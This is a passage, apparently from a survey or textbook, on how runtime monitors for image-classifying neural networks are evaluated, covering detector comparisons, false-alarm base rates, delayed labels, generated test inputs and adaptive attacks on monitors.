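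The exact rankings may not be reliable. Two other monitors, Energy and MaxLogit, measure almost the same thing, since MaxLogit takes the largest of the numbers that go into softmax and Energy takes a smoothed version of that maximum. They should therefore score similarly, but in the published comparison their scores add up to 1.00 for each of the five kinds of image, for instance 0.65 and 0.35 on noise. This suggests that the program reads one monitor's output in the wrong direction. Such a mistake would not explain GradNorm's results, because reversing its output would make it perfect on inverted colours and very poor on noise.

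Tuning also affects the results. Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors to flag CIFAR-10 pictures as unfamiliar to a digit network, on the condition that each accepted at least 70 per cent of ordinary digits. The Gaussian monitor caught the most unfamiliar pictures, but it accepted only about 70 per cent of the digits, so it may simply have been stricter. A fair comparison needs both the share of unfamiliar pictures caught and the share of ordinary digits accepted, and an engineer needs to decide beforehand which failures matter.

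### Most alarms can be false even with a good monitor

Suppose a network processes 10,000 inputs and is wrong on 2 per cent of them. A monitor catches 80 per cent of the errors and flags 5 per cent of the correct outputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, or about 25 per cent, are real, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. The monitor is still useful because it lowers the error rate among accepted outputs from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. As with a judge model, the share of real alarms depends on how often the network fails. If it were wrong on 20 per cent of inputs, 80 per cent of the alarms would be real.

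Without labels, an engineer knows only that the monitor raised 650 alarms and accepted 9,350 outputs. A monitor that flagged 6.5 per cent of outputs at random would produce the same totals, but on average only 13 of its alarms would be for wrong outputs. The engineer can't calculate either the 80 per cent or the 25 per cent until someone finds out which outputs were wrong.

The two figures also require different labels. Checking the alarms is enough to calculate the 25 per cent. Calculating the 80 per cent also requires checking accepted outputs, of which only about one in 234 is wrong. A random sample of 1,000 accepted outputs would contain about four errors. That would suggest about 37 missed errors in total and a catch rate of 81 per cent, but with so few errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 94 per cent.

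### When the correct answer arrives later

In some systems, the correct answer becomes known after the network has produced its output. A biopsy may show whether a growth was malignant, and a borrower eventually repays a loan or defaults. This comes too late for that output, but engineers can compare the monitor's past decisions with the correct answers and adjust its threshold.

However, the monitor's decisions can determine which correct labels become available. If a hospital sends every flagged scan to a specialist and acts on the rest automatically, it learns which alarms were real but little about the errors the monitor missed. A lender that refuses every applicant whose output the monitor flags has the opposite problem, because nobody finds out whether those people would have repaid. The hospital can learn about missed errors by also sending the specialist a random sample of unflagged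 scans.

Delay also matters when conditions change. If loans take two years to turn bad, the lender is measuring how well its monitor worked on applicants from two years ago. In driving, the wait may be only seconds, but a car's safe arrival does not prove that every output along the way was right.

### Testing a monitor with generated inputs

Engineers can also test monitors before use by generating inputs. Monitizer does this by adding noise, changing the contrast, rotating images or running an adversarial attack. If the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar images, the program can label each altered image as unfamiliar because it made the change itself. But a slight change may not make an image unfamiliar, so someone has to choose how strong the change should be.

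Images from other datasets cause a similar problem. Azeem and colleagues found a picture in a traffic-sign collection that a CIFAR-10 network could correctly classify as a truck, and they argue that accepting it should not lower a monitor's score. Cheng and colleagues cite their own test as an example of poor practice because pictures of clothing were the only unfamiliar data they used.

If the aim is to detect errors, a tester also needs the correct label for each generated image and usually copies it from the seed image. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog. If it doesn't, the tester may penalize the monitor for rejecting an output that only happens to match the old label.

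An attacker who knows about the monitor can look for inputs that make the network give a wrong output and the monitor accept it. The attacks used by Guérin, Dang and their colleagues targeted only the network, so their results are weak evidence of how a monitor would perform against such an attacker. This is a concern because many earlier adversarial defences resisted standard attacks but failed once researchers adapted the attacks to them. A monitor that uses the network's activations may be especially vulnerable, since a perturbation that changes the output also changes the activations. Checking against a separate sensor should make it harder to mislead the network and the monitor together, though two cameras in the same fog can still both fail.

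A monitor's catch rate is a test result, so like any other it depends on correct labels. The table compares monitoring with the three approaches to testing.

| Approach | When it runs | Question it addresses | Where correct answers enter | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Before use | Can a small change to this input cause an error? | The tester copies the seed's label to the changed input | Whether a stronger attack would succeed, and how often the network fails in use |
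| Coverage-guided generation | Before use | Do inputs that cause new activity inside the network reveal errors? | The seed's label usually decides whether a mutant counts as a failure; some tools use disagreement between networks instead | Whether the network is right elsewhere, and whether higher coverage means better testing |
| Label-free oracles | Before use or on live inputs | Do several outputs contradict one another or break a rule? | A person decides that the rule holds, or that only one answer can be right | Often which output is wrong, and whether consistent outputs are right |
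| Runtime monitors | During use | Is this output doubtful enough to flag? | Labels often help to build the monitor, sometimes set its threshold, and are always necessary to measure its catch rate | Whether a particular flagged output is wrong or an accepted one is right |
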